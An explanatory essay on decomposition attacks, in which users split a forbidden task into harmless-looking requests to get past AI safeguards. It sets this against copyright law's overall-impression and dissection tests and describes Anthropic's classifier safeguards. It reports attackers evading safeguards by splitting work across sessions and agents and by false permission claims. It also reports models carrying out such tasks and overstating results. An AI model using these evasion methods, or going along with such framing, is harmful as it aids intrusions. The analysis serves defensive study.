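# Judging Harm Piece by Piece or as a Whole: Decomposition Attacks and the Lesson of Copyright

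## Harm that appears only when harmless answers are combined

In a decomposition attack, someone misuses an AI model by splitting a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, submitting them separately, and combining the answers. The usual safeguards check for a harmful request or a harmful answer, and a decomposition attack may contain neither. This raises the question of whether a safety system should judge each answer separately, the whole conversation, everything a customer has ever asked, or the combined result.

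The same problem can arise in an everyday case. Suppose a school pays for a tutoring service that runs on a language model, and the service has a firm rule against writing essays that count towards a grade. A pupil asks for fifteen hundred words on why the Roman Republic fell, and the service refuses. She then asks for a defensible thesis about the fall of the Republic, a five-point outline to support it, and a sample paragraph on each point, one at a time. A good human tutor might do any one of these seven things with a clear conscience, but together they give the pupil the essay that the service refused to write.

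Whether the service broke its rule depends on how much of the evening one looks at. The unit of judgement is the material that a person or a program judges at one time. Piecewise judgement considers each request or answer separately, and on that basis each of the seven answers counts as tutoring. Whole-record judgement considers a conversation or an account's history as a whole, and on that basis the answers amount to an essay. (Computer scientists often call safeguards of the first sort stateless and those of the second stateful.) The result also depends on where the record ends. A session is one continuous conversation or agent run, after which the model normally starts afresh. If the pupil asks for the thesis and outline on Monday and the paragraphs on Thursday, no session contains the whole essay, but her account's history does. If she and a friend ask for half each and swap, neither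 account's history contains the whole essay.

Software does most of this judging. Developers train the model to refuse some requests, and they typically add a safety classifier, a second model that flags or blocks requests or answers it scores as harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, rates such filtering as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but warns that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by breaking a request into smaller steps.

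A better classifier would not solve the tutoring service's problem. Some other pupil will ask for the same paragraph on Roman land reform because she wants to see how a historian handles evidence, and her request may match the first pupil's word for word. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that when honest users want the same pieces as attackers, better classification of the current request alone cannot distinguish between them. The paragraph is dual use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Blocking it stops the cheat but also wrongs the honest pupil, which raises the classifier's false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags.

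Even the whole record does not show whether a pupil cheated. A conscientious pupil could ask the same seven questions, study the answers and then write her own essay. Her history would look exactly like the cheat's, because the two differ only in what they do afterwards, which the service cannot see.

There is also the matter of how much the service helped. The pupil already had a textbook, a search engine and perhaps a weaker chatbot with no rule about essays. Those are her baseline: the tools and information a person already has. Uplift is what she can do with the model beyond what she could do without it. Bengio and colleagues define an uplift study accordingly, as a comparison of how people perform a task with an AI system and how they perform it with some relevant baseline, such as the internet without AI. For misuse in particular, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking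 Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, write it as a subtraction:

Δ(*T*) = *r*_attack(*T*) − *r*_weak(*T*)

*T* is a set of forbidden tasks. The first term is the share of them that an attacker completes with help from a strong, guarded model, and the second is the share that a weak model without safeguards completes when asked directly. Δ is the difference. In the essay example, with invented numbers, if the weak chatbot produces a passing essay on 30 of 100 titles and the pieces from the tutoring service add up to a passing essay on 75, the uplift is 45 points. If the baseline is instead a book in the school library with model essays on 90 of those titles, the service gave no uplift.

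The result also depends on the unit of judgement. An evaluator who tested the seven answers one at a time would find that a single paragraph on land reform hardly ever helps a failing pupil pass. Each of the seven results would be near zero, although the combined result is 45.

### A formal statement

Three researchers at Oxford have written the definition down in symbols. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe a user *U* who has a harmful intent *h*. That intent belongs to a larger set, 𝓗, of everything harmful or disallowed. The user splits *h* into an ordered sequence of *k* sub-requests, *S* = ⟨*q*₁, …, *q*ₖ⟩, such that two conditions hold:

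⋃ᵢ *q*ᵢ ⊨ *h*, and for every *i* from 1 to *k*, *q*ᵢ ⊭ *h*

The sign ⋃ gathers the sub-requests together. In logic, the sign ⊨ means that one thing entails another; here it means "is enough to accomplish", and the struck-through version means "is not enough to accomplish". So the requests together achieve the goal, but no single one does. In the tutoring case, *h* is the graded essay, *q*₁ is the request for a thesis, *q*₂ for the outline, and *q*₃ to *q*₇ for the paragraphs, so *k* is 7. That length is realistic, since *k* runs from three to thirteen, with a median of seven, in the harmful tasks that Pramod and colleagues took from an earlier dataset.

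The two conditions are looser than they look because they concern only what a request can accomplish, and a request that accomplishes little may still be plainly impermissible. "Write paragraph three of my graded coursework" does not yield an essay, so it satisfies the second condition, yet any classifier given the school's rule would block it. The hard cases are those in which every *q*ᵢ would also pass inspection, which Pramod and colleagues treat as a further aim of the attacker rather than part of the definition.

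The notation also doesn't specify when harm occurs. A pupil who has the thesis, the outline and four of the five paragraphs arguably already has a short essay. Somebody has to decide which request put the goal within reach, and the dataset just mentioned labels that sub-request for each harmful task. The set 𝓗 is also hard to specify. The three researchers acknowledge that nobody can list every harmful intent in advance, so any written policy that stands in for 𝓗 will be incomplete.

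Sun and colleagues use a stricter definition, which can change how many attacks are counted. A task qualifies only if the guarded service refuses it when asked outright, the attacker's own smaller model cannot do it without the service, and that smaller model can split it into requests that a classifier, seeing each alone, ought to allow. The second condition makes the baseline part of the definition, so a pupil who could have copied the essay from a library book meets the Oxford conditions but not these.

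### Decomposition and jailbreaking

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced decomposition attacks under that name and scored them by how much closer they brought the questioner to a forbidden answer. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak model that does not can together produce output that neither produces alone.

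Both groups distinguish their subject from the jailbreak, a much better known attack in which someone writes prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards and make it produce forbidden content. The pupil would be jailbreaking the tutoring service if she got all fifteen hundred words at once by claiming to be a teacher who needed a model answer. The log would then contain one answer that breaks the rule, and anybody who read that answer would see the violation, whereas none of the answers to her seven small requests breaks the rule on its own.

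Glukhov and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from decomposition attacks by what counts as success. A jailbreak either gets the model to produce the forbidden text or fails, while a decomposition attacker wants knowledge and can gain more or less of it. Sun and colleagues also distinguish decomposition from multi-turn attacks, which spread a forbidden objective over a conversation, because in decomposition none of the individual answers has to be one the provider prohibits.

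The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Training a model to resist known jailbreaks does not address misuse of answers the developer was content for it to give. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model could enable misuse without ever producing a malicious output. In one experiment, they tested whether models could write working software with a deliberate security flaw. The pairing that gained most, Claude 3 Opus with the openly available Llama 2 70B, succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model exceeded about 3% by itself. Those models are long out of date, the tasks were synthetic, and GPT-4 did the grading, but the gap is too wide to attribute to grading noise.

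The term "jailbreak" sometimes includes decomposition. Bengio and colleagues list splitting a task as a type of jailbreak, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used the word just as broadly. A claim that a model "resists jailbreaks" may or may not cover decomposition, and the reader has to check.

### Two cases from real use

Anthropic's broad use of the word comes from its account of the best-known case, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and made it public that November. The attackers, whom Anthropic believes with high confidence to have been a Chinese state-sponsored group, targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates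 that its coding tool, Claude Code, carried out 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decision points. According to the company's full report, each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", and the model was not given the wider purpose.

The attackers split up their requests and also lied about who they were and why they were asking, and an outsider cannot tell how far the campaign would have gotten with only one of these tactics. Anthropic's short summary mentions the two side by side, while the full report calls the lie the key. The account is also Anthropic's own description of events on its product, and the company notes that it can see only how people use Claude.

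The campaign was eventually detected because the activity was sustained, which is a property of the whole record and not of any single request. By then it was well under way. Combining answers is also harder than the ⊨ in the formal statement implies. It takes labour and some skill, and a set of pieces that ought to be enough may not be if several of them are wrong. Claude sometimes overstated what it had found or reported login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results before relying on them.

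The second case covers many attackers. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, collected logs that AI coding assistants had left on attackers' machines and read what the attackers had typed. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, which Talos published in August 2026, reports that safeguards gave little protection across all the models and platforms in the collection. One effective way around them was to split risky work across sessions and files. The researchers explain that safeguards evaluate each request on its own and that a small fragment of an operation rarely sets them off, as the essay example would predict. In one toolkit, which its operators had used in several break-ins, mostly in Southeast Asia, more than a dozen AI agents shared the work and none had the full objective. Talos found little or no sign that any model had objected.

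News coverage emphasized task splitting, as in the headline of Mascellino (2026), *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*. The researchers' own post also describes other methods. One of the most common ways to get past a safeguard was to claim permission, which the model accepted without checking. A system that read the whole record might not have done better against this method, since the record would include the false claim.

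Some models did object, but in one case the objections came too late. An operator with little programming skill was building a tool for flooding websites with traffic. Over a single conversation his real purpose became clear, and the model objected repeatedly and with increasing force, but it had already given him the basic working parts. In other logs a model asked for proof of authorisation before it would test a company's systems at all, and in at least one case the attacker switched to a model without safeguards.

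Dual use was as much a problem for the investigators as it is for the classifiers. Many of the logs showed people looking for security flaws, which is legitimate work when the system's owner has agreed to it. Even with time to study the logs, rather than the fraction of a second a classifier has, Talos found it difficult to tell whether some of these people were working for a real client or had invented one.

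Neither case shows how common decomposition is. Logs recovered from careless attackers are not a representative sample, and Talos does not report how many used splitting. Brown and colleagues call such attacks "common in practice", citing misuse reports from the AI companies. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) shows experimentally that the attack can work across separate sessions, but says it cannot establish how often people use it without access to private usage logs. The public evidence better supports this more cautious position. Capable groups have used decomposition in operations that did real damage, but its share of all misuse is unknown.

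A provider that wants to act on this must still choose whether to check the seven answers against its rules one by one or to check the essay. Judges in copyright cases have faced a similar choice for decades. When an author claims that a film copied her novel, the court can compare the elements of the two works, many of which anyone may use, or it can compare the impression each work makes as a whole.

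## How copyright law compares works: overall impression and dissection

Copyright gives authors control over copies of their work, but it protects only how they express their ideas, not the ideas themselves, so anyone may write a novel about a shipwreck. A court has little to decide when a rival reprints an author's chapters word for word, but the case is harder when no sentence has been copied. *A Fresh Look at Tests for Nonliteral Copyright Infringement* (Samuelson, 2013) gives the example of a writer who takes the detailed plot of someone else's drama and writes new dialogue for it.

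In the United States, such a case depends on whether the two works are "substantially similar", which has a narrower meaning in court than in conversation. In *The Filtration Problem in Copyright's 'Substantial Similarity' Infringement Test*, Sprigman and Hedrick (2019) write that an author must prove that she owns the copyright, that the defendant copied from her instead of arriving at something similar independently, and that he copied enough of the protected elements of her work. Substantial similarity is the last of these requirements. The Copyright Act does not say how much copying is enough. It defines an infringer as anyone who violates the owner's rights, which Sprigman and Hedrick call a tautology, so judges have had to work out the standard.

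Copyright leaves much of any work free for others to use, including its ideas, facts and stock elements. Stock elements, which lawyers call *scènes à faire*, are the things an audience expects in a work of that kind, such as a walking bass line in a blues. Wording is also unprotected if an idea can be stated in only one or very few ways. Two works can therefore look or sound very much alike without infringement because both authors used the same unprotected material.

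Judges have compared works in two ways. Under an overall-impression test, they or a jury compare the works by their total effect on an ordinary observer. Dissection means breaking each work into elements and comparing those separately. It is usually combined with filtration, which means setting aside the elements that anyone may use before comparing the rest. The five main tests came from the two federal appeals courts that Samuelson considers most influential on this question, the Second Circuit, which sits in New York, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast.

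### Five tests from 1930 to 1992

In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit compared a play with a film. In Anne Nichols's Broadway comedy *Abie's Irish Rose*, a young Jewish man secretly marries an Irish Catholic woman, and their fathers rage until grandchildren reconcile them. In Universal's later film *The Cohens and the Kellys*, a Jewish family and an Irish family are already feuding when their children secretly marry. Hand observed that any play can be described at many levels of generality. The most detailed is the full text, followed by the sequence of scenes without the dialogue, then an outline of the plot without most of the incidents, and finally perhaps only a theme. Copyright protects a play only up to some level of generality, because otherwise the first author to use an idea would own it.

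Hand did not claim to know where the boundary between idea and expression lies. Judge Anthony Johnstone quoted Hand's admission in the Ninth Circuit's *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026), a dispute over a tattoo: "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can." Hand could still decide the case before him. The two works shared a quarrel between fathers, a marriage, grandchildren, a reconciliation and stock comic characters. He held that this was too general for anyone to own, and Universal won.

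In *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), Ira Arnstein accused the composer Cole Porter of copying several of his songs, including some that Arnstein had never published. To explain how Porter could have heard them, Arnstein alleged that Porter had hired stooges to follow him and ransack his home. The trial judge called this "fantastic" and ended the case without a trial. The Second Circuit reversed, over one dissent, holding that a jury should decide whether to believe Arnstein.

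Judge Jerome Frank, who wrote the opinion, separated two questions. The first was whether the defendant had copied at all. Frank allowed expert witnesses and close dissection on this question, since detailed similarities are evidence of copying. The second was whether the defendant had taken so much that the copying was improper. Here he called experts and dissection "irrelevant" and left the decision to the impression of lay listeners, who are the audience for popular music.

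Samuelson finds three faults in this scheme. First, Frank confusingly used "copying" and "similarity" in two senses. If two maps contain the same mistakes, for example, the mistakes show that one mapmaker copied from the other, but they may not be expression that anyone can own. Second, the order of the questions may hurt defendants, because jurors who have just found that a defendant copied may be more inclined to find that he copied too much. Third, Frank designed the scheme for defendants who deny copying, but many defendants, perhaps most, admit that they took something and argue that it was free for anyone to use. If the scheme is read literally, the jury in those cases goes directly to the lay impression, and nobody separates the free elements from the protected ones.

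Both sides can quote Hand, who had sat with Frank on *Arnstein*, because he later gave the overall-impression side its best-known formula. He asked whether an ordinary observer, "unless he set out to detect the disparities", would be inclined to overlook them and regard the two works' aesthetic appeal as the same.

In *Roth Greeting Cards v. United Card Co.* (1970), United's cards closely resembled Roth's in their characters, lettering, phrases and arrangement of words. The trial judge found that most of the similarities were ideas or stock elements, such as commonplace phrases, which nobody can own. The Ninth Circuit agreed about many of the parts but still found infringement. It held that the text, the artwork, their arrangement and the association between them had to be considered "as a whole", and that the cards were the same "in total concept and feel".

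Judges soon used the phrase to reach the opposite result. *Grapes of Roth, Part II* (2025), by law professor Bruce Boyden on the Marquette Law School Faculty Blog, traces how courts have used it. In 1976 the Second Circuit heard a claim over a children's book in which a lost girl describes her mother only as the most beautiful woman in the world. The search is long because the mother is not conventionally beautiful. A *Sesame Street* magazine had printed a two-page story with the same plot but different dialogue, pictures and setting. The judges considered the sequence of events stock, found that the rest had an entirely different "total feel", and ruled for the magazine.

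A year later the Ninth Circuit built the phrase into a formal test. Sid and Marty Krofft produced *H.R. Pufnstuf*, a children's television programme with costumed characters. An advertising agency told them it was basing a McDonald's campaign on the programme and acknowledged that it would have to pay them a fee. It then told them that McDonald's had cancelled the campaign, but went ahead without a licence and used former Krofft employees to design the costumes and sets. At trial, McDonald's relied on dissecting the characters' clothing, colours, features and mannerisms. Its lawyers pointed out, for example, that Pufnstuf wore a cummerbund while the mayor of McDonaldland wore a diplomat's sash. The jury found infringement, and in *Krofft v. McDonald's* (1977) the appeals court agreed, because the commercials had "captured the 'total concept and feel'" of the programme.

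The *Krofft* test has two steps, and the author has to succeed at both. In the extrinsic step, the court lists specific features, such as the type of artwork, the materials, the subject and the setting, and compares them, with experts if necessary. If the works are similar enough on those features, the jury moves to the intrinsic step and decides, without experts or dissection, how an ordinary reasonable person would respond to the two works.

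The extrinsic and intrinsic steps have kept their names, but their meanings have changed. In 1977 the extrinsic step compared the works' ideas, which Sprigman and Hedrick call an error because similarity of ideas is no ground for liability. Judges later added broader features, such as theme and mood, to the list of what this step compared. By *Shaw v. Lindheim* (1990) the list covered almost everything one could state in words, and the Ninth Circuit redefined the extrinsic step as an objective comparison of expression. That left the intrinsic step with only the juror's own sense of likeness, and the *Shaw* judges themselves described that step as "virtually devoid of analysis".

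*Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992) went furthest towards dissection. Altai had hired a programmer from Computer Associates, who brought some of his old employer's source code with him and used it in a new product. When Altai's managers learned of this, they had other programmers rewrite the affected parts without access to the code. Altai accepted liability for the first version, and the dispute was over the second, which shared structure with the original but no copied lines. The Second Circuit set out three steps:

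1. *Abstraction.* The court describes the program at several levels, from individual instructions up to its overall purpose, as Hand had done with plays.
2. *Filtration.* At each level it removes ideas, whatever efficiency or outside constraints such as the hardware dictate, and anything already in the public domain.
3. *Comparison.* It compares what is left with the defendant's program.

Very little was left, and Altai won on the second version. The judges also let experts help with the final comparison, because an ordinary observer has no useful impression of source code. Other courts use the method mainly for software. William Patry, author of a standard copyright treatise, called it "the most complicated copyright 'test' ever conceived" (quoted in Hickey, *Reframing Similarity Analysis in Copyright*).

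### The error each side finds in the other

Two hypothetical cases illustrate both errors. Suppose a work has 100 elements, of which 80 are stock and 20 are the author's own. A later writer uses 70 of the stock elements. A reader who goes by overall impression may well call the two works substantially similar, although the later writer took nothing that belonged to the author. Now suppose that all 100 elements are stock, and that the author's only contribution was to choose and arrange them. The later writer takes all 100 in the same order. A judge who filters out stock elements one at a time has nothing left to compare and rules for the later writer, even though that writer copied the author's selection and arrangement.

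One objection to judging works by overall impression is that the Copyright Act does not protect any idea or "concept", yet jurors are told to compare the works' "total concept and feel". Judge Kim Wardlaw makes this point in *Sedlik*, and cites the leading treatise, *Nimmer on Copyright*, for the complaint that it is hard to imagine anything more amorphous than "feel". A work's feel may also come entirely from elements that anyone can use. Two blues songs in the same key with the same walking bass line will feel alike to most listeners. Sprigman and Hedrick explain that to judge such songs properly, jurors would need to know what is common in the genre, pick out the bass line, and then "un-hear" the similarity, and doubt that many juries could do this.

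Defenders of comparing works as a whole reply that a combination can be original even when none of its parts is. The Supreme Court accepted this in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991). Rural published a telephone directory and refused to license the listings to Feist, which copied them anyway for its own directory. The Court held that names and telephone numbers are facts, which others may copy "at will", but that a person who compiles facts can own the selection and arrangement if she made those choices herself and they show a minimal degree of creativity. Rural had listed its subscribers' basic details in alphabetical order, which showed no creativity, so Feist had not infringed its copyright.

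A directory with an original selection and arrangement would have fared better. Suppose an editor picks forty restaurants out of two thousand and groups them by the sort of evening each one suits. Every name and address is still a fact that a rival may use in his own guide, but if he reprints her forty restaurants in her groups, he has taken the one thing she contributed. The Ninth Circuit treats portrait photographs in much the same way. A photographer can own the selection and arrangement of elements such as the sitter's face and pose, even though nobody owns those elements in isolation.

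*Feist* therefore supports more than one side. As Wardlaw stresses, the justices reached their result by dissection and filtration and never mentioned overall impression. But they made clear that the arrangement is one of the elements to look for. Dissection misses a protected combination only when whoever does it leaves the combination off the list of elements, as the trial judge in *Roth* seems to have done.

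Johnstone reads *Roth* this way, arguing that "total concept and feel" began as a name for what later cases call the protectable selection and arrangement of unprotected elements. He adds that the extrinsic step now covers selection and arrangement, so the original reason for a separate holistic step has largely gone. Boyden, by contrast, calls the phrase "empty verbiage" and maintains that the *Roth* judges never filtered out the unprotected elements. But the two agree on what a sound comparison should contain. If they are right, much of the dispute between overall impression and dissection is about who makes the comparison and whether they have to give reasons.

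### Why the tests work badly in practice

Samuelson thinks part of the problem is that courts have too many tests and hardly any guidance on when to use each. She would have them do some dissection in almost every case but adjust the emphasis to the kind of work. She would give more weight to aesthetic effect the more artistic or fanciful the work is, and rely more on dissection for factual and functional works, where copyright can protect less. This fits the cases fairly well. Greeting cards and costumed mayors succeed or fail by their effect on an audience, while the useful parts of a scheduling program or a telephone directory are mostly things competitors need to be free to use.

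Sprigman and Hedrick argue that the failure occurs when the case passes from judge to jury. A judge usually does the filtering before trial, when a defendant asks her to end the case. She sets aside the free elements and considers whether a reasonable jury could find infringement based on what remains. If it could, she must send the case to the jury, even if she thinks the defendant should win. The jurors then compare the complete works, including everything the judge set aside. Clearer instructions would help with a novel, where a judge can tell the jury to ignore a stock character. They would help less with music, and Sprigman and Hedrick warn that their proposals are unlikely to eliminate the problem.

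Boyden argues that so empty a phrase lasted because judges, not juries, decided most of these cases in the 1980s, and they filtered without saying so. His best example is a 1982 dispute over two plush snowmen. Both had two snowballs for a body, black button eyes, a V-shaped mouth, two red buttons, a scarf and a hat. The majority measured the buttons (up to two inches across on one toy, about one inch on the other) and the gaps between them, compared the hats, the scarves and the softness of the material, and then concluded that the "total concept and feel" was different. In effect, they had dissected the toys, discounted what any snowman must have, and compared the rest.

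Boyden compares the phrase "total concept and feel" with a baseball coach's advice to his pitcher to throw strikes and keep batters off the bases, an example he takes from the literary theorist Stanley Fish. A professional pitcher knows what the advice leaves out, but a spectator called down from the stands does not. Judge Guido Calabresi of the Second Circuit similarly described the phrase as shorthand for a careful comparison that judges had already carried out, but jurors get the phrase without the training behind it.

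Hickey doubts that the choice of test matters as much as the literature assumes. He cites Katherine Lippman's study of federal appeals court opinions, which found that copyright owners won at about the same rate under each of the three main tests. Perhaps judges and jurors reach an intuitive conclusion and then use the test to explain it. The similar win rates do not prove this, because lawyers know which test their local court applies and can settle the cases they would lose under it. Such settlements would make the win rates more similar even if the tests differed substantially.

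How the comparison is framed may matter more. One copied page is a tiny part of an encyclopedia and a larger part of a short story, and courts have not agreed on whether to measure it against the original work or the later one. They also disagree about how much weight to give differences between the works. Hand wrote in 1936 that no plagiarist can excuse himself by showing how much he did not steal, yet judges routinely treat numerous differences as a reason to find for the defendant.

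### Experiments on lay judgement

Overall-impression tests depend on ordinary people judging similarity consistently and on the right grounds. Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan examined this in *Judging Similarity* (2014) by asking lay participants to compare pairs of works. They gave some participants information that should not affect the comparison, such as that copying had taken place or how much labour had gone into the original. These participants tended to rate the same works as more similar than the others did.

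Samuelson feared this spillover from the two questions in *Arnstein*, because jurors have already heard the evidence of copying when they reach the question of improper taking. She thinks something similar happened in *Krofft*, where the jury was "almost certainly swayed" by the agency's conduct. Study participants do not deliberate as jurors do, and deliberation might weaken or strengthen the effect. Still, the result counts against the idea that an ordinary observer simply perceives how similar two works are.

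Music adds a difficulty because the copyright in a composition does not cover how a particular band plays it. Samuelson cites an experiment by Jamie Lund (2012), which found that lay listeners have trouble separating similarities of composition from similarities of performance and give considerable weight to performance. They may therefore think two different tunes are alike because they share a tempo and instrumentation, or fail to recognize a copied tune played in a new style.

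The psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1977 that judgements of similarity often depend on the order of the comparison. His participants rated North Korea as more similar to China than China was to North Korea. Hickey cites this research for the general point that the framing of a comparison can influence whether people see two things as similar.

None of these experiments shows that dissection gives better verdicts. Experts can disagree about which elements are stock, and evidence of copying can influence a judge who has read it, just as it can influence a juror. But dissection does produce a list of elements and reasons that another court can check.

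### Two recent rulings

In December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on two furniture disputes together in *Mio/konektra*. The Swedish manufacturer Asplund complained that dining tables sold by the retailer Mio closely resembled its own, and the Swiss manufacturer USM complained that the German online retailer konektra offered a copy of its modular shelving. In a question published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Swedish court had asked whether a judge should consider if the original work is recognisable in the later object or if the later object creates the same overall impression.

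The CJEU chose a test of recognisability, under which a judge must decide whether the later object reproduces creative elements of the protected work "in a recognisable manner". The court's press release, *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025), describes the same overall visual impression as "irrelevant", though the release does not bind the court. Commentators disagree about how far the judges went in rejecting overall impression in paragraph 86 of the ruling. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Author's own personality reflected in works of applied art*, the judges said that overall impression is a test for design rights, a separate and shorter form of protection, and so "cannot be decisive" in copyright. Codozasady.pl's *New rules of the game in copyright protection for designs* says they expressly rejected the test. This difference matters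 in practice because a judge may still treat a non-decisive factor as evidence.

On either reading, European judges must now start with a work's elements. They must "seek out and identify" the maker's creative choices before they can find that copyright exists, and taking even a relatively minor part of a work can infringe if that part expresses such choices. These choices can include the arrangement, since the CJEU notes that an object made entirely of familiar shapes may be original in how its maker put them together.

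The ruling still requires an observer to do the recognising, but the court never said who that is, as Rosati (2025) points out in *CJEU broadly follows AG and recognizability approach in Mio/konektra judgment*. An interior designer might recognise details in a table that a lay person would miss. The Wolters Kluwer commentary makes the same objection and adds that the court took the idea of recognisability from a case about sound recordings, where protection does not depend on originality.

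The American ruling came a month later, on 2 January 2026, in a case where the two methods gave opposite answers. In 1989 Jeffrey Sedlik photographed the jazz musician Miles Davis holding his fingers to his lips. Sedlik had arranged the fingers, hair, clothes and lighting. In 2017 the tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg, known as Kat Von D, traced the photograph on a light box, made a stencil from the tracing and tattooed the image on a friend's arm with the photograph hanging beside her. Her shop advertised the result as "100% exactly the same as the reference".

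The jurors examined the tattoo in person, on the friend's arm, and were instructed to make "a holistic comparison" of total concept and feel. They found no substantial similarity in six of the items Sedlik complained of: the tattoo, the tracing Von Drachenberg had made for it and four social media posts. She had conceded similarity for four other posts because the photograph appeared in them, and the jury excused those as fair use, a separate defence.

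The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict because an author must succeed at both steps, the jury had found no intrinsic similarity, and the circuit's earlier decisions leave that finding to the jury. But two of the three judges, Wardlaw and Johnstone, wrote separately to say that the circuit should abandon the intrinsic step. They would have found that the tattoo infringed if they had been free to decide the case themselves. Johnstone listed the choices by Sedlik that appeared in both the photograph and the tattoo: the finger pose, the expression, the hair, the light and shadow, and the angle of view. Von Drachenberg's changes, such as those to the background and some shading, mattered little by comparison.

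Critics of overall impression usually warn that it leads juries to find infringement too readily, but the judges in *Sedlik* thought it had the opposite effect. Wardlaw suggests one reason: an ordinary observer may seldom feel that a photograph and a tattoo are alike, however closely one follows the other. These jurors knew about the tracing and the stencil. Going by the experiments on lay judgement, this should have biased them towards finding infringement. One verdict does not refute those experiments, but it shows that knowing about copying need not determine a jury's impression.

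The structure of the test makes such a result hard to correct. An author must succeed at both steps, so the intrinsic step can only defeat a claim that has passed the extrinsic one. If a jury finds infringement because stock elements impressed it, the defendant can appeal, and the judges will filter those elements out. But when an author loses on overall impression, the judges have nothing to review. Johnstone reports that the circuit has never reversed a jury's finding of no infringement under the intrinsic test.

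Johnstone and Wardlaw would both leave these cases to juries. Wardlaw would focus the test on separating protected elements from unprotected ones and drop "total concept and feel." Johnstone would still defer to juries on similarity, but would give them a legal standard to apply and let a court correct them when they misapply it. In Bloomberg Government's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace 'Similarity' Test*, Goldman, who teaches copyright law, cautions that no similarity test is perfect and that a replacement may be tricky. *Sedlik* would not have been easy even with filtration, because the jurors would still have had to decide how much of the portrait was the photographer's work and how much was just Miles Davis's face.

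## The case for judging each request and answer separately

Judging each request separately lets other people check the reasons for a decision, as dissection does in copyright. A school can print its rule about graded essays before term starts, and the tutoring service can apply the rule to each request as it arrives. If the service refuses a pupil's request, she can look up the part of the rule it supposedly broke and complain if she thinks the service misread it.

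Judging answers separately also lets the service act in time, because it checks each one before releasing it. A pattern in someone's history shows up only after several pieces have gone out, as in the Talos log, where the model objected too late. Piecewise judgement also doesn't require anyone to keep a record of what each pupil has asked.

Judging each request separately most helps the conscientious pupil, whose history looks exactly like a cheat's. A system that adds up her requests will treat her as a suspect for asking a tutor ordinary questions. A system that judges each request separately will treat her seventh question the same way as anyone else's first.

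These advantages depend on users knowing that a rule exists. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, users could not see its safeguards against helping to build frontier language models. AI researchers objected sharply. Anthropic apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It made those safeguards visible but warned that users might see more false positives. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a user whose request is blocked sees a notice that another model has taken over, a label on the answer naming that model, and a way to report a mistaken block. This is a limited form of appeal, because the page presents reports as a way to improve the safeguards and does not offer a ruling on the individual request.

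### How the first Constitutional Classifiers worked

In January 2025 Anthropic described a piecewise system in detail in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025). The system was designed to stop people using Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It starts with a "constitution", here a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The version for chemical weapons lists explaining high-school chemistry as permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals as forbidden. Anyone with the list can see how the system ought to behave, and the developers can amend it when a new danger appears.

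A classifier needs examples to train on, so the researchers had a language model write requests in every category on the list, with both harmful and harmless answers. They made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and adding known jailbreak techniques. They also added many harmless requests to reduce false positives.

They then trained two classifiers. One reads the request. The other reads the answer as the model writes it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, without seeing the request. After *n* tokens it estimates

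*p*(*y* = 1 | *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ)

which is the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given the tokens so far. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the system stops the answer there. Users can therefore read a harmless answer as it appears, while a harmful one breaks off partway.

Separating the two classifiers leaves a gap, because some answers can be understood only alongside the question. Sharma and colleagues trained the request classifier to block attempts to exploit this gap. Exchange classifiers later addressed it more directly by reading each answer together with the conversation that led to it.

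To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked across ten forbidden questions. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their reports showed all ten questions answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. Decomposition was a common technique, but it was not one of the two most common in the most successful reports.

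The prototype was far too strict to sell, since it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. The researchers then built an improved version that covered only chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, though the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. It also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. It blocked 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. But Sharma and colleagues tested this version only with automated attacks, and the months of human testing were on the prototype.

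### Four categories and a safety margin

Fable 5 is a much more capable model that has rules of this kind. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic initially gave only to selected partners. When Fable 5's classifiers catch a request, an older, less capable Claude model usually answers instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

Most cybersecurity skills are dual use, so a single rule against "hacking help" would block defenders along with attackers. Anthropic instead trained the classifiers to distinguish four categories of use and published examples of each:

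| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
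| Benign use | Secure coding; debugging; analysing logs; teaching | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

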